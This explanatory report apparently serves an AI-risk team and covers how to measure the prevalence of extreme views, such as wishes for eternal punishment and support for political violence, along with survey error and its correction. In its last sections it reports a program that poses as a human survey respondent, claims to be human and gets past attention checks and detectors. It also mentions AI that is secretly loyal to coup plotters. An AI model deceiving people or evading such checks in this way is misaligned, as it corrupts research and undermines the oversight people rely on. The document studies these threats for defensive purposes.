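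For newer models, the team has to rely largely on system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's abilities and risks. In its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judges that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help attackers who already have substantial resources, but that the model falls short of the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. If this is right, AI currently helps small organised groups more than lone beginners. Anthropic is assessing its own product, though it had no commercial reason to exaggerate the danger to that extent.

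In computer security the barrier is probably falling faster, because an attacker needs no laboratory and an AI system can do much of the work. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber risk in its own safety framework. OpenAI lets only a small group of testers use the model's full cyber abilities, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

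In the formula, such restrictions keep N small. If a thousand vetted testers have access instead of a million customers, and f is one in a million, the risk falls from 63% to 0.1%. But the true N is larger than the official list, because it includes anyone who steals the model, gets round the refusals, or later obtains a similar model without restrictions. A planner who relies on restricted access should therefore estimate how long the restrictions will last.

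### Capture of a state or an AI company

People who capture a state can use the work of millions who don't share their beliefs. Althaus and co-authors point out that fanatical movements contain true believers, people who conform under pressure, and cynical opportunists. Some Nazi party members may have been only moderately antisemitic when they joined. They then found that extreme statements helped their careers and that dissent could get them killed, and some may have changed their real beliefs to match.

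A ruling party can therefore function with relatively few committed members. The Chinese Communist Party has more than 100 million members, and Althaus and co-authors guess that perhaps 5 to 25% of them truly believe in communism. They cite a Pew Research analysis in which 40% of party members believed in feng shui, a belief that is hard to reconcile with Marxist materialism. China's present government is not fanatical by their standards, but fanatical leaders could also rule through a party with few true believers.

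Their data on mass killing show how much harm has followed from control of a state. They collected 116 events since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people and together killed 266 million. The ten worst account for 68% of those deaths. In the events that killed more than 500,000 people, totalitarian regimes, which try to control private life as well as politics, caused about 153 million deaths, or 60%. Other authoritarian regimes caused 30%, and democracies less than 3%. Of the 174 million deaths they attribute to fanatics, almost 80% happened under totalitarian regimes.

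So fanatics did most of their killing when they controlled a state. One exception is the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China, a holy war led by a self-proclaimed messiah. It killed more than 20 million people, although the rebels never captured the existing government.

Several judgement calls affect these totals. For three nineteenth-century cases, including the Taiping Rebellion, the count includes deaths from disease and hunger because the records are too poor to separate them. It also includes the Ukrainian famine under Stalin, classed as deliberate, but excludes about 30 million deaths in Mao's Great Leap Forward and 25 to 30 million in the famines of British India. If the totals were adjusted for world population, the Napoleonic Wars would most likely enter the top ten, and the number of cases driven by fanaticism would fall from eight to seven. Changing any of these choices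 would not overturn the finding that fanatics contributed to most of the deaths.

A more serious limit for the team's purpose is that the data cover only catastrophes and who caused them. The data leave out the many fanatical groups that never came near power, so nobody can use them to calculate a given group's chance of success. The team can use them to judge how bad capture can be, but it needs other evidence to estimate how likely capture is.

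Althaus and co-authors argue that fanatics are somewhat more likely to attempt a coup, because they despise compromise and are certain of their cause, and that they may also be better at it. Fanatics accept great personal risk, trust each other, and readily use terror against opponents who are divided and hesitant. Hitler first tried to seize power by force in 1923 and turned to elections only after that failed.

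In the past, coup plotters needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and any of them could refuse. Some researchers fear that AI will weaken this protection. Developers might build systems that are secretly loyal to one person, or a small group might get sole use of AI abilities that make a coup possible. AI might also allow a coup through clever manipulation, with very little bloodshed. That would attract people who would never order soldiers to shoot, so the pool of possible plotters would grow well beyond fanatics.

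Suppose that 20 people have enough control over leading AI systems to attempt something like this. If each has the one-in-a-million chance of trying that was assumed for the general public, the total risk under the access formula is 0.002%, and the colleague can ignore it. If each has a one-in-a-hundred chance, because ambitious and ruthless people are more likely to reach such positions, the risk is 18%. A national survey can't distinguish between these cases, so the team has to look at the 20 people and at what would stop them.

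Bostrom's work supports the same conclusion. When only a few states can start a catastrophe, he thinks making even some of them more peaceful could help greatly. That is still difficult, but easier than changing the minds of nearly everyone in the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

A critic can object that people with respectable, mainstream beliefs have also done mass harm, so a team that searches for fringe views is looking in the wrong place. Anti-communist purges in Indonesia killed between 500,000 and a million people in 1965 and 1966, with encouragement and intelligence support from the United States, which saw itself as the defender of freedom. The famines in British India happened under a government that believed in free markets.

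The authors reply that fanaticism also drove the Indonesian killings, in the form of an anti-communism that divided the world into good and evil and justified any means. They say American officials violated the principles of their own system, and so had to hide their actions from Congress and the public. Democracies can also discover and correct such crimes through a free press, courts and elections, which totalitarian states lack by design.

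The point about correction is a good one, and the low share of deaths attributed to democracies supports it, although that share would rise if democracies also took some blame for killings by governments they supported. But if any atrocity by a liberal state counts as a lapse into fanaticism, as the rest of the reply implies, it becomes hard to name an atrocity that would count against the theory. Althaus and co-authors do attribute two of the worst ten mainly to other causes. They attribute King Leopold's rule in the Congo to greed and World War I to rivalry between great powers. If anti-communism could become fanatical inside an elected government, as the reply also implies, then a dangerous view need not be a fringe view, and the team should look at what powerful people are willing to do for beliefs that everyone around them shares.

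### Mass political support

Some harms require the consent or help of a large part of the public, as in a referendum on what AI may do to convicted criminals. For this route, unlike the others, a survey of the general population measures almost exactly what the team wants to know, and the team can safely ignore a view held by one person in a million.

A minority can influence politics without winning a vote. Althaus and co-authors consider a future in which humanity decides together how to use advanced AI. They think a majority would plausibly block the worst proposals, because fanatics will most likely remain a minority. But a fanatical bloc could trade its votes for harmful concessions. Requiring much more than half the votes for major decisions would make such concessions harder to pass, but it would also let the bloc veto things that nearly everyone else wants.

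A minority might also grow by changing what other people regard as normal. Centola and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, tested how large a minority has to be to do this. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups. In each round, members met in pairs, saw a picture and proposed a name for it, earning money if their names matched. Each group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added a minority of confederates who always proposed a different name.

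The old name survived unless confederates made up about a quarter of the group or more, in which case most of the others switched to the new one. Close to that threshold, one extra confederate could decide the outcome. This is good evidence that tipping points exist and that a group can look stable shortly before it changes. The colleague therefore has less reason than it seems to be confident that a view with 20% support will stay at 20%.

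The 25% figure is much less reliable than the finding that a threshold exists. The researchers expect it to vary with the setting, for instance with how far back people remember what others did. The experiment also made switching very easy. The names had no moral content, people had no reason to prefer the old one except that others used it, and they lost money by sticking to it once enough partners had changed. No second group of confederates defended the old name regardless of losses. Most people have strong reasons to reject the torture of their enemies, and many would resist it even at a personal loss, so the threshold for a view that supports it could be far higher, or there might be none.

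In one respect, an extreme view may be easier to establish than a new name. The participants only had to change what they said, and nobody asked whether they sincerely preferred the new name. Extreme movements can often succeed without changing private opinions too. If people who privately object to a policy stop saying so because everyone else seems to accept it, its supporters can get their way with far fewer sincere believers than a majority.

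The team should be careful when comparing survey results with the 25% threshold. In some countries, the share of people who consistently endorse endless punishment comes close to a quarter. But the confederates were there to push one alternative, and they did so in every round. Someone who ticks "agree" in a survey may never mention the subject again, and may drop the view as soon as a friend objects.

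## Measuring how many people hold an extreme view

The team should measure how many people hold an extreme view before deciding that it is too rare to matter, because people are bad at guessing this. In *From Our Archives*, More in Common, an organisation that studies political division, describes a survey it ran in October 2020. It asked Americans whether physically attacking political opponents would be justified if their own party's candidate claimed the election was stolen. Among Democrats, 96% said no, as did 97% of Republicans, but members of each party believed that about half of the other party would support such attacks.

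Mernyk, Pink and colleagues (2022), in *Correcting inaccurate metaperceptions reduces Americans’ support for partisan violence*, found across four studies that people similarly exaggerate the other party's support for violence. They argue that this exaggeration is a major cause of people's own support for violence, presumably because someone who expects an attack feels entitled to prepare for one. If they are right, telling people the true figure should reduce that support.

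Later tests make that doubtful. Druckman (2023), in *Correcting misperceptions of the other political party does not robustly reduce support*, found that corrections have no effect when people also receive competing information, as they usually do outside an experiment. *Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective* pools 67 statistical tests from 12 studies and finds only weak evidence that corrections work. It also reports new experiments with 2,846 people, in which corrections had no consistent effect on support for violence. The team should therefore use a count for its own planning, and shouldn't expect publishing the figure to reduce support for violence.

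These studies show that people overestimate how many of their political rivals hold extreme views. They don't show whether people overestimate or underestimate how common a wish is when nobody discusses it at work, such as the wish to see enemies punished forever. The colleague's guess that almost nobody wants this could therefore be too high or too low.

### What a survey is worth

Measuring takes money and time, so the team should work out how much knowing the answer would improve its decision. Decision theorists call this the value of information.

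Suppose that responding to an extreme view uses resources worth 10 units and prevents 40 units of harm if the view is common, but prevents none if it is rare. A team thinks there is a 20% chance that the view is common. If it responds without finding out, the expected result is 0.2 × 40 − 10 = −2. Doing nothing yields 0, so a team that can't measure how common the view is should do nothing.

A perfect survey would let the team respond only if the view is common. The team would have a 20% chance of gaining 40 − 10 = 30 and would otherwise lose nothing, for an expected gain of 6. The survey is therefore worth up to 6 units to the team.

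Real surveys make mistakes. Suppose that this one has a 90% chance of showing a common view to be common, but also a 30% chance of making a rare view look common. If the team responds whenever the view looks common, the expected result is

0.2 × 0.9 × 30 − 0.8 × 0.3 × 10 = 5.4 − 2.4 = 3.

The mistakes halve the survey's value. When the view looks common in the survey, the chance that it really is common is only about 43%. That still justifies the response, which is worthwhile whenever the chance is above 25%.

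The value also depends on what the team believed beforehand.

| Chance that the view is common | Best result without a survey | Value of a perfect survey | Value of the imperfect survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 20% | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| 90% | 26 | 1 | 0 |

The imperfect survey has no value in the top and bottom rows because the team would ignore its result. Someone who is 99% sure that a view is rare would rationally attribute an alarming result to error, and someone who is 90% sure that it is common would respond to it even if the survey suggested it was rare. A colleague who refuses to pay for a cheap survey may therefore be reasoning correctly from a confident starting point, and the dispute is then over whether that confidence is justified.

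Measuring is also pointless when a single holder with access to a dangerous technology could do the damage, because even an accurate result wouldn't change the plan. Nor could a survey rule out a lone attacker. If a survey of 1,000 people finds no holders, up to about 0.3% of the population could still hold the view, which is about 780,000 adults in the United States. The team would do better to spend the money on restricting the technology or vetting the people who can use it.

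### Why rare views look common

Suppose that ten people in a sample of 1,000 hold an extreme view. If one of them hides it, the survey counts nine. If 4% of the other 990 tick the wrong box, the survey counts about 40 more. The published figure is then 4.9% instead of 1%, and four-fifths of the people counted don't hold the view. Mistakes in the other direction can't make up for this, because there are only ten holders to miss. With a view that half the population holds, the two kinds of mistake would roughly cancel out.

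The same thing happens with harmless questions. *It's JAMA time, baby! Junk science presented as public health research* (2025), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, gives the example of *Sports Illustrated*. According to the magazine, fewer than 3% of American households buy it, but 15% of people in national surveys claim to be current subscribers.

Some wrong answers come from people who aren't paying attention. Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues (2022), in *Current research overstates American support for political violence*, explain how the answer options can increase the resulting error. A widely used question about how far violence by one's own party is justified offers five answers: "not at all", "a little", "a moderate amount", "a lot" and "a great deal". Researchers count everything except "not at all" as support, so someone who picks an option at random will appear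 to support violence four times out of five. If nobody supported violence but 31% of respondents answered at random, the survey would show 24.8% support.

Some people answer surveys carelessly because they want the payment. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) calls them "bogus respondents". In February 2022, Pew asked an opt-in sample (people who had volunteered online) whether they were licensed to operate a class of nuclear submarine. 12% of those under 30 said yes, as did 24% of those who described themselves as Hispanic. The true share of Americans with such a licence rounds to zero. Pew suspects that some bogus respondents give a false age or ethnicity to pass the screening questions for paid surveys.

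People who answer as a joke also inflate the estimate a little. Westwood and colleagues looked for them by asking about shark bites, since far more people claim to have been bitten than could have been. About 2.7% of their sample claimed a bite. If all of these people also claimed to support some atrocity, a true figure of 1% would be measured as nearly 4%. The effect in this study was smaller. When the researchers removed both the jokers and the people who were just cheering for their party, average support for violence fell only from 1.42 to 1.39 on their scale.

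Survey respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown, especially if they have no opinion or find it confusing. Researchers can detect this tendency by showing a random half of the sample the opposite statement. Suppose 15% of one half agree that the heads of AI companies are plotting to kill most of humanity, and 95% of the other half agree that there is no such plot. These figures add up to 110%. Chance aside, that can happen only if some people would agree with whichever statement they were shown.

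Vague wording distorts survey results even when people answer honestly and attentively. If a question asks about support for "violence", some people may think of a shove and others of a murder, so the result combines support for both in unknown proportions.

Concealment is the one common error that makes a view look rarer than it is. Bond (2022), in *Ascertaining True Attitudes in Survey Research*, calls measuring political attitudes after serious threats to public safety "an enormous task". Someone who wants AI developers dead has good reason not to say so. Westwood and colleagues tested for a mild form of concealment, using a standard scale of how much people like to present themselves in a good light. People who scored high on it reported no less support for violence than others. This makes ordinary embarrassment a less likely explanation for low figures, but it isn't much evidence about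 people who hide their views because they fear the police.

### One in five, or one in thirty

In December 2023 an opt-in poll made headlines when it found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed with the statement "The Holocaust is a myth." YouGov and *The Economist* ran the poll, according to Good Authority's *A viral poll result got debunked*.

Pew suspected an error because the poll had measured a rare view among young adults, a group that bogus respondents often claim to belong to. In January 2024, Pew asked 5,140 adults on its own panel the same question, word for word. It recruits this panel by mailing a random sample of home addresses, so nearly every adult in the country has a chance of being chosen. Only 3% of adults under 30 agreed, the same share as in every other age group.

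Pew also repeated a question on abortion as a check. In the opt-in poll, 48% of young adults said abortion should always be illegal or be illegal except in special circumstances, compared with 23% on Pew's panel. Other careful surveys, with somewhat different wording, had put opposition among young adults at 26 to 28%, much closer to the panel's result than to the opt-in poll's.

The identical wording can't explain the gap, and 17% of young Americans are unlikely to have changed their minds about the Holocaust within a month, so the gap probably comes from a difference in who answered. Pew didn't identify individual bogus respondents in the December poll, so its explanation is an inference, but its earlier tests support that inference. In one, Pew asked three opt-in samples and three probability panels 16 yes/no questions. Young and Hispanic respondents in the opt-in samples were much more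 likely than others to say yes to ten or more, which implied combinations of traits that hardly anyone has. Very few people of any age did this on the probability panels.

Even 3% may be too high. Pew says it would never have written the question this way, because the agree/disagree format leads some people to agree out of habit, "is a myth" is ambiguous, and some people may answer an offensive question in anger. The figure was 3% in every age group, which could result from a small, steady rate of error or from equal levels of real denial.

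Some worrying results hold up under better measurement. On the same panel, young adults were less likely than older ones to say that Israel has a right to exist, and other careful polls broadly agree. Opt-in polls can predict elections about as well as other methods. An error of a few points is a minor problem when the true figure is 48%, but it can account for almost the whole result when the true figure is 1%.

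### The dispute over political violence

Westwood and colleagues ran four survey experiments in 2021 to find out how much of Americans' reported support for political violence is real. In one, people read a news story about a driver who hit members of the other party with his car. In two others, they read about a political murder. The researchers then asked which state the event happened in, which the story mentioned up to three times, and treated people who didn't know as disengaged.

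| Share who called the attack justified | Everyone | Disengaged | Engaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car attack | 21% | 38% | 12% |
| Murder | 10% | 34% | 4% |
| Murder, with a different survey company | 10% | 28% | 6% |

When the question offered only two answers, disengaged respondents split almost evenly between them. When it offered five, they most often chose the neutral middle option. Both patterns suggest that many of them weren't expressing an opinion. In the first murder experiment, 99% of engaged respondents wanted the killer to face criminal charges.

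The researchers found 2.9% support, compared with a median of 18.5% in earlier surveys. Much of that difference comes from the wording of the question. When they asked their own respondents the older, general question about violence, between 19% and 26% of the engaged ones gave an answer that counted as support. Removing careless respondents lowers the figure somewhat, but asking about a particular murder instead of "violence" lowers it much more. The 18.5% figure has some validity, but it measures a much milder and vaguer view than readers probably imagined.

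Nathan Kalmoe and Lilliana Mason, the political scientists who popularised the older question, replied in the same journal with *A holistic view of conditional American support for political violence*. They say their book already showed how much the answers depend on wording. The share of people giving a violent answer ranged from 1%, who said they had been physically aggressive in politics, to 80%, who approved of violence in the American Revolution. Kalmoe and Mason also object that the attention test relies on a trivial detail, the name of a state in a passage of about 100 words. They argue that aggressive people are more likely both to miss such details and to support violence sincerely. If so, the test removes some of the people the survey is meant to find. Kalmoe and Mason add that the original paper's appendix gets some of the states wrong.

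In *Reply to Kalmoe and Mason*, Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues say they both excluded the disengaged people and calculated how high support could be if those people's true views were unknown. For the murder story, if true support among the disengaged is anywhere from 0 to 20%, support in the whole population is at most about 6.9%. They also cite an independent replication that used a different attention test and different questions, and also found that careless answers inflated the figures.

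This answers most of the objection, because support for political murder stays low even if the disengaged are several times as violent as everyone else. But the 20% ceiling is an assumption, and without it the upper limit rises to about 25%, which makes the range too wide to be useful. The two sides largely agree about wording. When Kalmoe and Mason asked people what they had meant by violence, some had been thinking of property crime, and others had not been thinking of violence at all.

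Later surveys show the same gap between particular and general questions. *Uncommon and nonpartisan* reports 3% support for assault, 2.4% for arson and 1.7% for murder. By contrast, *Views on democracy and political violence in the United States in 2025* reports that in 2024, 26.2% of respondents considered violence usually or always justifiable for at least one of 17 political objectives. Wintemute, Crawford and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in views of democracy and society and support for political violence*, ran that survey on Ipsos's KnowledgePanel, a probability panel, so a poor sample isn't the reason for the higher figure. Part of the reason may be that people are more likely to make at least one mistake when they answer 17 questions. If each respondent had an independent 1% chance of ticking the wrong box on each question, about 16% would appear to support violence for at least one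 objective. The rest may be sincere, but a person who would accept some violence for one cause out of 17 needn't hold an extreme view.

Careless answers also distort who seems to hold a view. Someone who clicks at random through one question will probably do the same on the next, so unrelated traits appear to go together. In one of the experiments, support for violence seemed to be 82 percentage points higher among people with the most aggressive personalities than among those with the least. The difference was 20 points when the analysis included only engaged respondents and the question was more precise. The AI risk team has reason to be suspicious of any finding that people with one horrible wish tend to have others, because a few people who tick everything would produce the same result.

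### Correcting the count

A researcher who knows a survey's sensitivity and false positive rate can correct its estimate of how many people hold a view. The sensitivity is the share of holders of the view who are counted as holders, and the false positive rate is the share of non-holders who are counted as holders. These rates describe how the survey classifies individual respondents, whereas the error rates in the value-of-information example described its overall result.

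The observed figure adds together the holders whom the survey finds and the non-holders whom it mistakes for holders:

observed = sensitivity × true prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − true prevalence).

Solving for the true prevalence gives

true prevalence = (observed − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate).

If a hypothetical survey question has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 4%, an observed 5% corrects to (5 − 4) / (90 − 4), or about 1.2%, and an observed 14% corrects to 10 / 86, or about 11.6%. The correction reduces the smaller figure by about three-quarters and the larger one by less than a fifth.

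The trouble is that nobody knows the false positive rate exactly, and for a rare view the answer depends almost entirely on it.

| Assumed false positive rate | True prevalence if 5% is observed | True prevalence if 14% is observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.6% | 15.6% |
| 2% | 3.4% | 13.6% |
| 4% | 1.2% | 11.6% |
| 5% | 0% | 10.6% |

An observed 14% means the view is fairly common whichever row is right, but if the observed figure is 5%, either one person in 18 or nobody could hold the view.

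Sampling error adds further uncertainty. With 1,000 respondents and the 4% rate, the corrected 1.2% has a margin of about 1.6 percentage points either way, so it can't be distinguished from zero. The corrected 11.6% has a margin of about 2.5 points, so the conclusion still holds.

Concealment has the opposite pattern. If only half of the people who hold the view admit it (a sensitivity of 50%), an observed 14% implies a true share of about 22%, while an observed 5% implies only about 2%.

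One way to estimate the false positive rate is to ask about something that is almost never true, like having a submarine licence. If the 12% rate Pew found for young adults had applied to the Holocaust poll, and sensitivity had been 90%, the correction would have lowered 20% to about 10%, still more than three times what Pew found on its own panel. But the rate varies from question to question, and it is probably easier to agree by accident with a vague statement than to claim a naval qualification. The two opt-in surveys were also nearly two years apart.

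The formula can also show that an assumption is wrong. With a false positive rate of 4%, Pew's observed 3% would give a negative corrected estimate. Chance aside, the rate on Pew's panel can't have been above 3%, because there would then have been more false positives than people who agreed.

### What the remedies cost

Attention checks are the easiest remedy, since they add only a question or two. But as Kalmoe and Mason point out, the checks also exclude some sincere people, who may be more extreme than average. Researchers should therefore publish survey results both with and without the respondents who fail, along with a range like the one Westwood and colleagues calculated. Checks also miss people who read just carefully enough to get paid.

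Asking about the same view several times filters out random clicking better than asking once. Someone who answers yes/no questions at random has a 50% chance of endorsing a view once, but only about a 6% chance of endorsing it four times in a row. If 8% of the sample click at random, they add 4 percentage points to the estimate from a single question, but only half a point to the share who give the extreme answer all four times. Some of the questions have to be reversed so that people who agree with everything aren't counted. A longer survey costs more, and bored respondents answer carelessly. It also misses more people who hold the view. If each question independently catches 90% of them, only 66% will give the extreme answer all four times. For a rare view, repeated questions are usually still better, because false positives distort the estimate more than missed holders do.

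Specific questions reduce ambiguity, but a researcher needs many of them to cover what a single vague one seemed to cover. For example, asking people whether they would support burning down an AI executive's house doesn't measure their support for attacks on data centres. The answers also can't be compared with those from older polls that asked about violence in general.

A list experiment estimates how many people hold a view that they might conceal if asked directly. The researcher gives a random half of the sample a list of, say, four harmless statements and asks how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other half get the same list with the sensitive statement added. If the second group agree with 0.1 more statements on average, about 10% of people hold the sensitive view, though no individual has had to say that they hold it. This works only if the extra statement doesn't change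 how people respond to the others, and if people report their count honestly.

The privacy of a list experiment makes it much less precise than a direct question. If the number of statements people agree with typically varies by about one from person to person, a list experiment with 1,000 respondents has a margin of error of roughly plus or minus 12 percentage points. If 5% of 1,000 respondents say yes to a direct question, the margin is about 1.4 points. A list experiment would need more than 80,000 people to match that.

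Careless respondents also bias list experiments. People who pick a number at random will average 2 on a list of four items and 2.5 on a list of five, so half of them will appear to hold the view. If they make up 8% of the sample, they add 4 percentage points to the estimate, as they would with a direct yes/no question. A list experiment is therefore reasonable for measuring a view that many people hold and hide, but not one that hardly anyone holds.

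Probability panels address bias in who answers a survey. They cost much more than opt-in samples because researchers have to draw addresses, write to people and keep them on the panel. They don't fix vague questions, as the 26.2% figure shows. They are also too small for studying people with very rare views. A panel of 5,000 would include only about five people who hold a view shared by one person in 1,000.

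### Answers written by AI

All of these methods work only if the respondents are people. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a program that completes online surveys by itself. Westwood gave it an invented age, education, income and home state for each survey, and it stored its earlier answers to stay consistent. It imitated human reading times and mouse movements, and typed its answers letter by letter with plausible mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials covering 20 kinds of attention check. It ran on o4-mini, an OpenAI model that is now much less capable than newer systems.

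A small number of false answers could change the result of a close poll. Westwood looked at seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, with about 1,600 respondents on average. Between 10 and 52 fake respondents would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead. A similarly small number can distort estimates of how many people hold a rare view. If 32 of 1,600 respondents falsely claim to hold it, its measured share rises by two percentage points.

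But AI answers may also hide extreme views. Westwood gave his program the Need for Chaos scale, a questionnaire that measures the wish to see society torn down. The program strongly avoided agreeing with the statements and never endorsed two of them. He suspects that the model's safety training played a part, and says a simple change to the program's instructions removed this tendency. Someone who uses AI just to collect survey payments has no reason to make that change. If such programs made up a fifth of a sample and always gave the mild answer, a view that 10% of people hold would show up as 8%. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a review of this literature, likewise warns that AI answers can make attitudes look less extreme than they are. Careless human answers mostly make rare views look more common, so a researcher who sees an odd result may not know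 whether to correct it up or down.

Researchers dispute how often this happens in practice. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) say that Westwood showed only that a program can finish a survey once someone gives it the link. The program would also have to join a panel, build up a credible history and get past checks that compare many accounts over time, they argue. They also complain that Westwood hasn't released his code, so nobody can test his claim. One of them works for Prolific, which supplies survey respondents, and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their letter.

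The best evidence that the problem is still small also comes from Prolific. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a 2026 study in which a detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, the tool flagged about 16% of 400. In an earlier trial, it had correctly sorted 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people. The flagged responses were mostly poor. This suggests they came from old-fashioned scripts rather than chatbots, because the chatbots the researchers tested did better than humans on nearly every measure.

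Prolific paid for the study and built the tool, and Westwood objects that outsiders can't examine the tool. The trial also used known AI systems, so it can't show how the tool would do against a program designed to get past it. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that existing detectors easily caught people who had pasted in AI text, but did little better than chance against programs that played a whole invented person. Those programs still left traces in their behaviour, and a simple method that combined several traces did clearly better than the best existing detector. Prolific's low figure is believable for ordinary cheating by well-vetted respondents in early 2026, but it is weak evidence about a determined attacker.

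A more ordinary worry is that people take surveys themselves but get an AI to help. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports that 45% of participants in a small trial run had copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. Some surely had innocent reasons, but AI had obviously written some of the answers. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a worldwide trade in survey fraud, in which people abroad buy and sell accounts and fill in questionnaires they can barely read.

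*A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) recommends some easy countermeasures, such as telling people plainly not to use AI, asking them whether they did, and recording keystrokes. In its experiments, AI agents often identified themselves as AI and refused to fill in surveys meant for people. But Westwood instructed his program to behave like a human, and it always claimed to be one, so researchers can't rely on agents to identify themselves when users tell them to pose as people.

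Westwood thinks samples drawn from home addresses are likely to be immune to programs posing as people, because a program can't volunteer for them. That is another reason to pay for a probability panel when a decision depends on a small percentage. But panel members whose addresses are on file have more reason to hide a view that might interest the police. To measure support for violence against AI developers, the team may have to choose between a sample it can trust to be human and one whose members feel safe enough to answer honestly.

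## What surveys find about extreme wishes for advanced AI

Researchers have already tried to estimate how many people hold one of the team's four kinds of view, the wish to see enemies punished forever. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, by Althaus and co-authors, reports a survey of 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The main questions don't mention AI, but the researchers ask them because they fear that advanced AI could make such wishes easy to carry out.

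### The questions and the counting rule

Respondents rated three statements on a seven-point scale. The first was that if hell didn't exist or ceased to exist, "we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever". The second was that the respondent would, if able, create "a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever". The third was that the world should have such a system. Ratings of 5 or more counted as agreement, so the totals include people who agreed only mildly.

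The researchers counted a person as "consistent and concerning" only if, in addition to agreeing, they gave matching answers to two other questions. One asked how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and the person had to choose "Forever", the last of 11 options that began with "Not at all". The other asked what proportion of all people deserve unbearable pain forever, and the person had to set a slider to at least 1%, or about 80 million people. The rule therefore leaves out anyone who would reserve endless torment for a few tyrants, which is a milder but still extreme view.

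Only 1,084 respondents, or 35%, stayed in the analysis. They had passed two attention checks, said they had answered with complete honesty, and given a plausible age. An earlier question had asked what proportion of people deserve extremely happy lives, and the researchers also removed anyone whose two proportions added up to more than 110%. They allowed the extra 10 points for arithmetic mistakes and for people who changed their minds but couldn't go back to correct their earlier answer.

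| Statement | Agreed, US and UK | Agreed, other four countries | Met the full rule, US, UK and Pakistan | Met the full rule, China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We should create hell | 18–20% | 51–57% | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| We should have such a system | 13–18% | 39–53% | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system | 15% | 35–52% | 7–11% | 16–23% |

More than half of the 1,084 respondents said that at least 1% of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever, and a quarter said 7% or more. If these answers are sincere, the colleague who thought almost nobody wants this was badly wrong.

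### Careless answers

Random clicking can't explain the results. Someone clicking at random has a 3 in 7 chance of agreeing on the seven-point scale, then a 1 in 11 chance of choosing "Forever", and a 100 in 101 chance of reaching 1% if they set the slider to a random whole number. Multiplying these chances gives 3.9%, which is what the survey would have found if every respondent had clicked at random. It found 11 to 25% for the first statement. A few random clickers would make the wish look slightly rarer than it is. If they made up a fifth of the sample and the survey found 12%, the figure among everyone else would be about 14%.

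People who always click the last option are a bigger worry. If the scale ended with strong agreement, they would meet the first two conditions. Dragging both sliders to the end would disqualify them, because their percentages would add up to 200%. But if they set the sliders at random, about 60% of them would pass that test, and nearly all of those would count as wanting eternal torment. The attention checks probably caught some of them.

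Losing two-thirds of the respondents is also a serious problem. If nobody among those removed held the view, 12% of the remainder would be only about 4% of everyone recruited. The researchers report that their main result holds when they apply no exclusions and keep everyone who reached the questions, but this doesn't show that the extreme answers were sincere. If the removed people had all clicked at random, putting them back would have lowered the figure from 12% to about 7%. The figure held up, so many of them must have given extreme answers too. Some may have been sincere people who failed a check, but others may have been careless in a way that happens to produce extreme answers. The checks probably missed some people like that, who would be counted in the 12%.

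Althaus and co-authors also ran the analysis with stricter exclusions, keeping only the 748 people who were fluent in the survey's language, gave percentages that added up to no more than 100%, and wrote free-text answers that showed serious engagement. This group was somewhat less retributive, but its results were similar.

In the US and UK samples, 18 to 20% of people wanted hell created and 18 to 19% chose "Forever". If the two answers were unrelated, only 3 or 4% of people would have given both. At least 11% did, because that many met the full rule. Most of these people were therefore answering consistently, whether from conviction or from a habit of choosing extreme options.

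Pakistani respondents both wanted hell created and chose "Forever" only slightly more often than they would have if the two answers were unrelated. There, 51% wanted hell created, and between 32 and 43% chose "Forever", the range for the four countries outside the US and UK. If the answers were unrelated, 16 to 22% would have given both, and 25% did. Adding the slider condition reduced this to 10.5%. Only 13% of the Pakistani respondents had met the inclusion criteria, the lowest share of any country, and the authors call this their least reliable sample.

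China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey fall in between. If people's answers were unrelated, 16 to 25% would have met the first two conditions, and the slider would have ruled out some of them. Since 19 to 25% met all three, the answers are probably related, though less closely than in the US and UK. The Chinese data were noisy before any exclusions, when a quarter of respondents said that at least 58% of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever. After the exclusions, the top quarter gave answers of 10% or more. Part of that drop is automatic, because the rule about adding up percentages tends to remove people who gave very high ones.

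### Comparing countries

If the 1,084 people were spread evenly, each country would have about 181. The margin of error would then be about 5 percentage points for a result of 12% and about 6 for a result of 22%. With samples of that size, chance could explain the difference between a country at 14% and one at 19%, but not the gap between the two groups of countries.

Pakistan's margin of error is probably wider. If a sixth of the original respondents were Pakistani and 13% of them stayed in the sample, it would include about 67 Pakistanis, and 10.5% of them is seven people. The margin of error would then be about 7 points, so the true figure could be from 3% to 18%.

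These margins account only for chance. The US and UK agreement figures come from people recruited through Prolific, while the researchers used another company, Positly, in the other four countries. A difference between China and the UK could therefore be a difference between the two companies' paid respondents. The researchers also had an American sample from Positly, and comparing it with the American Prolific sample would help separate differences between companies from differences between countries.

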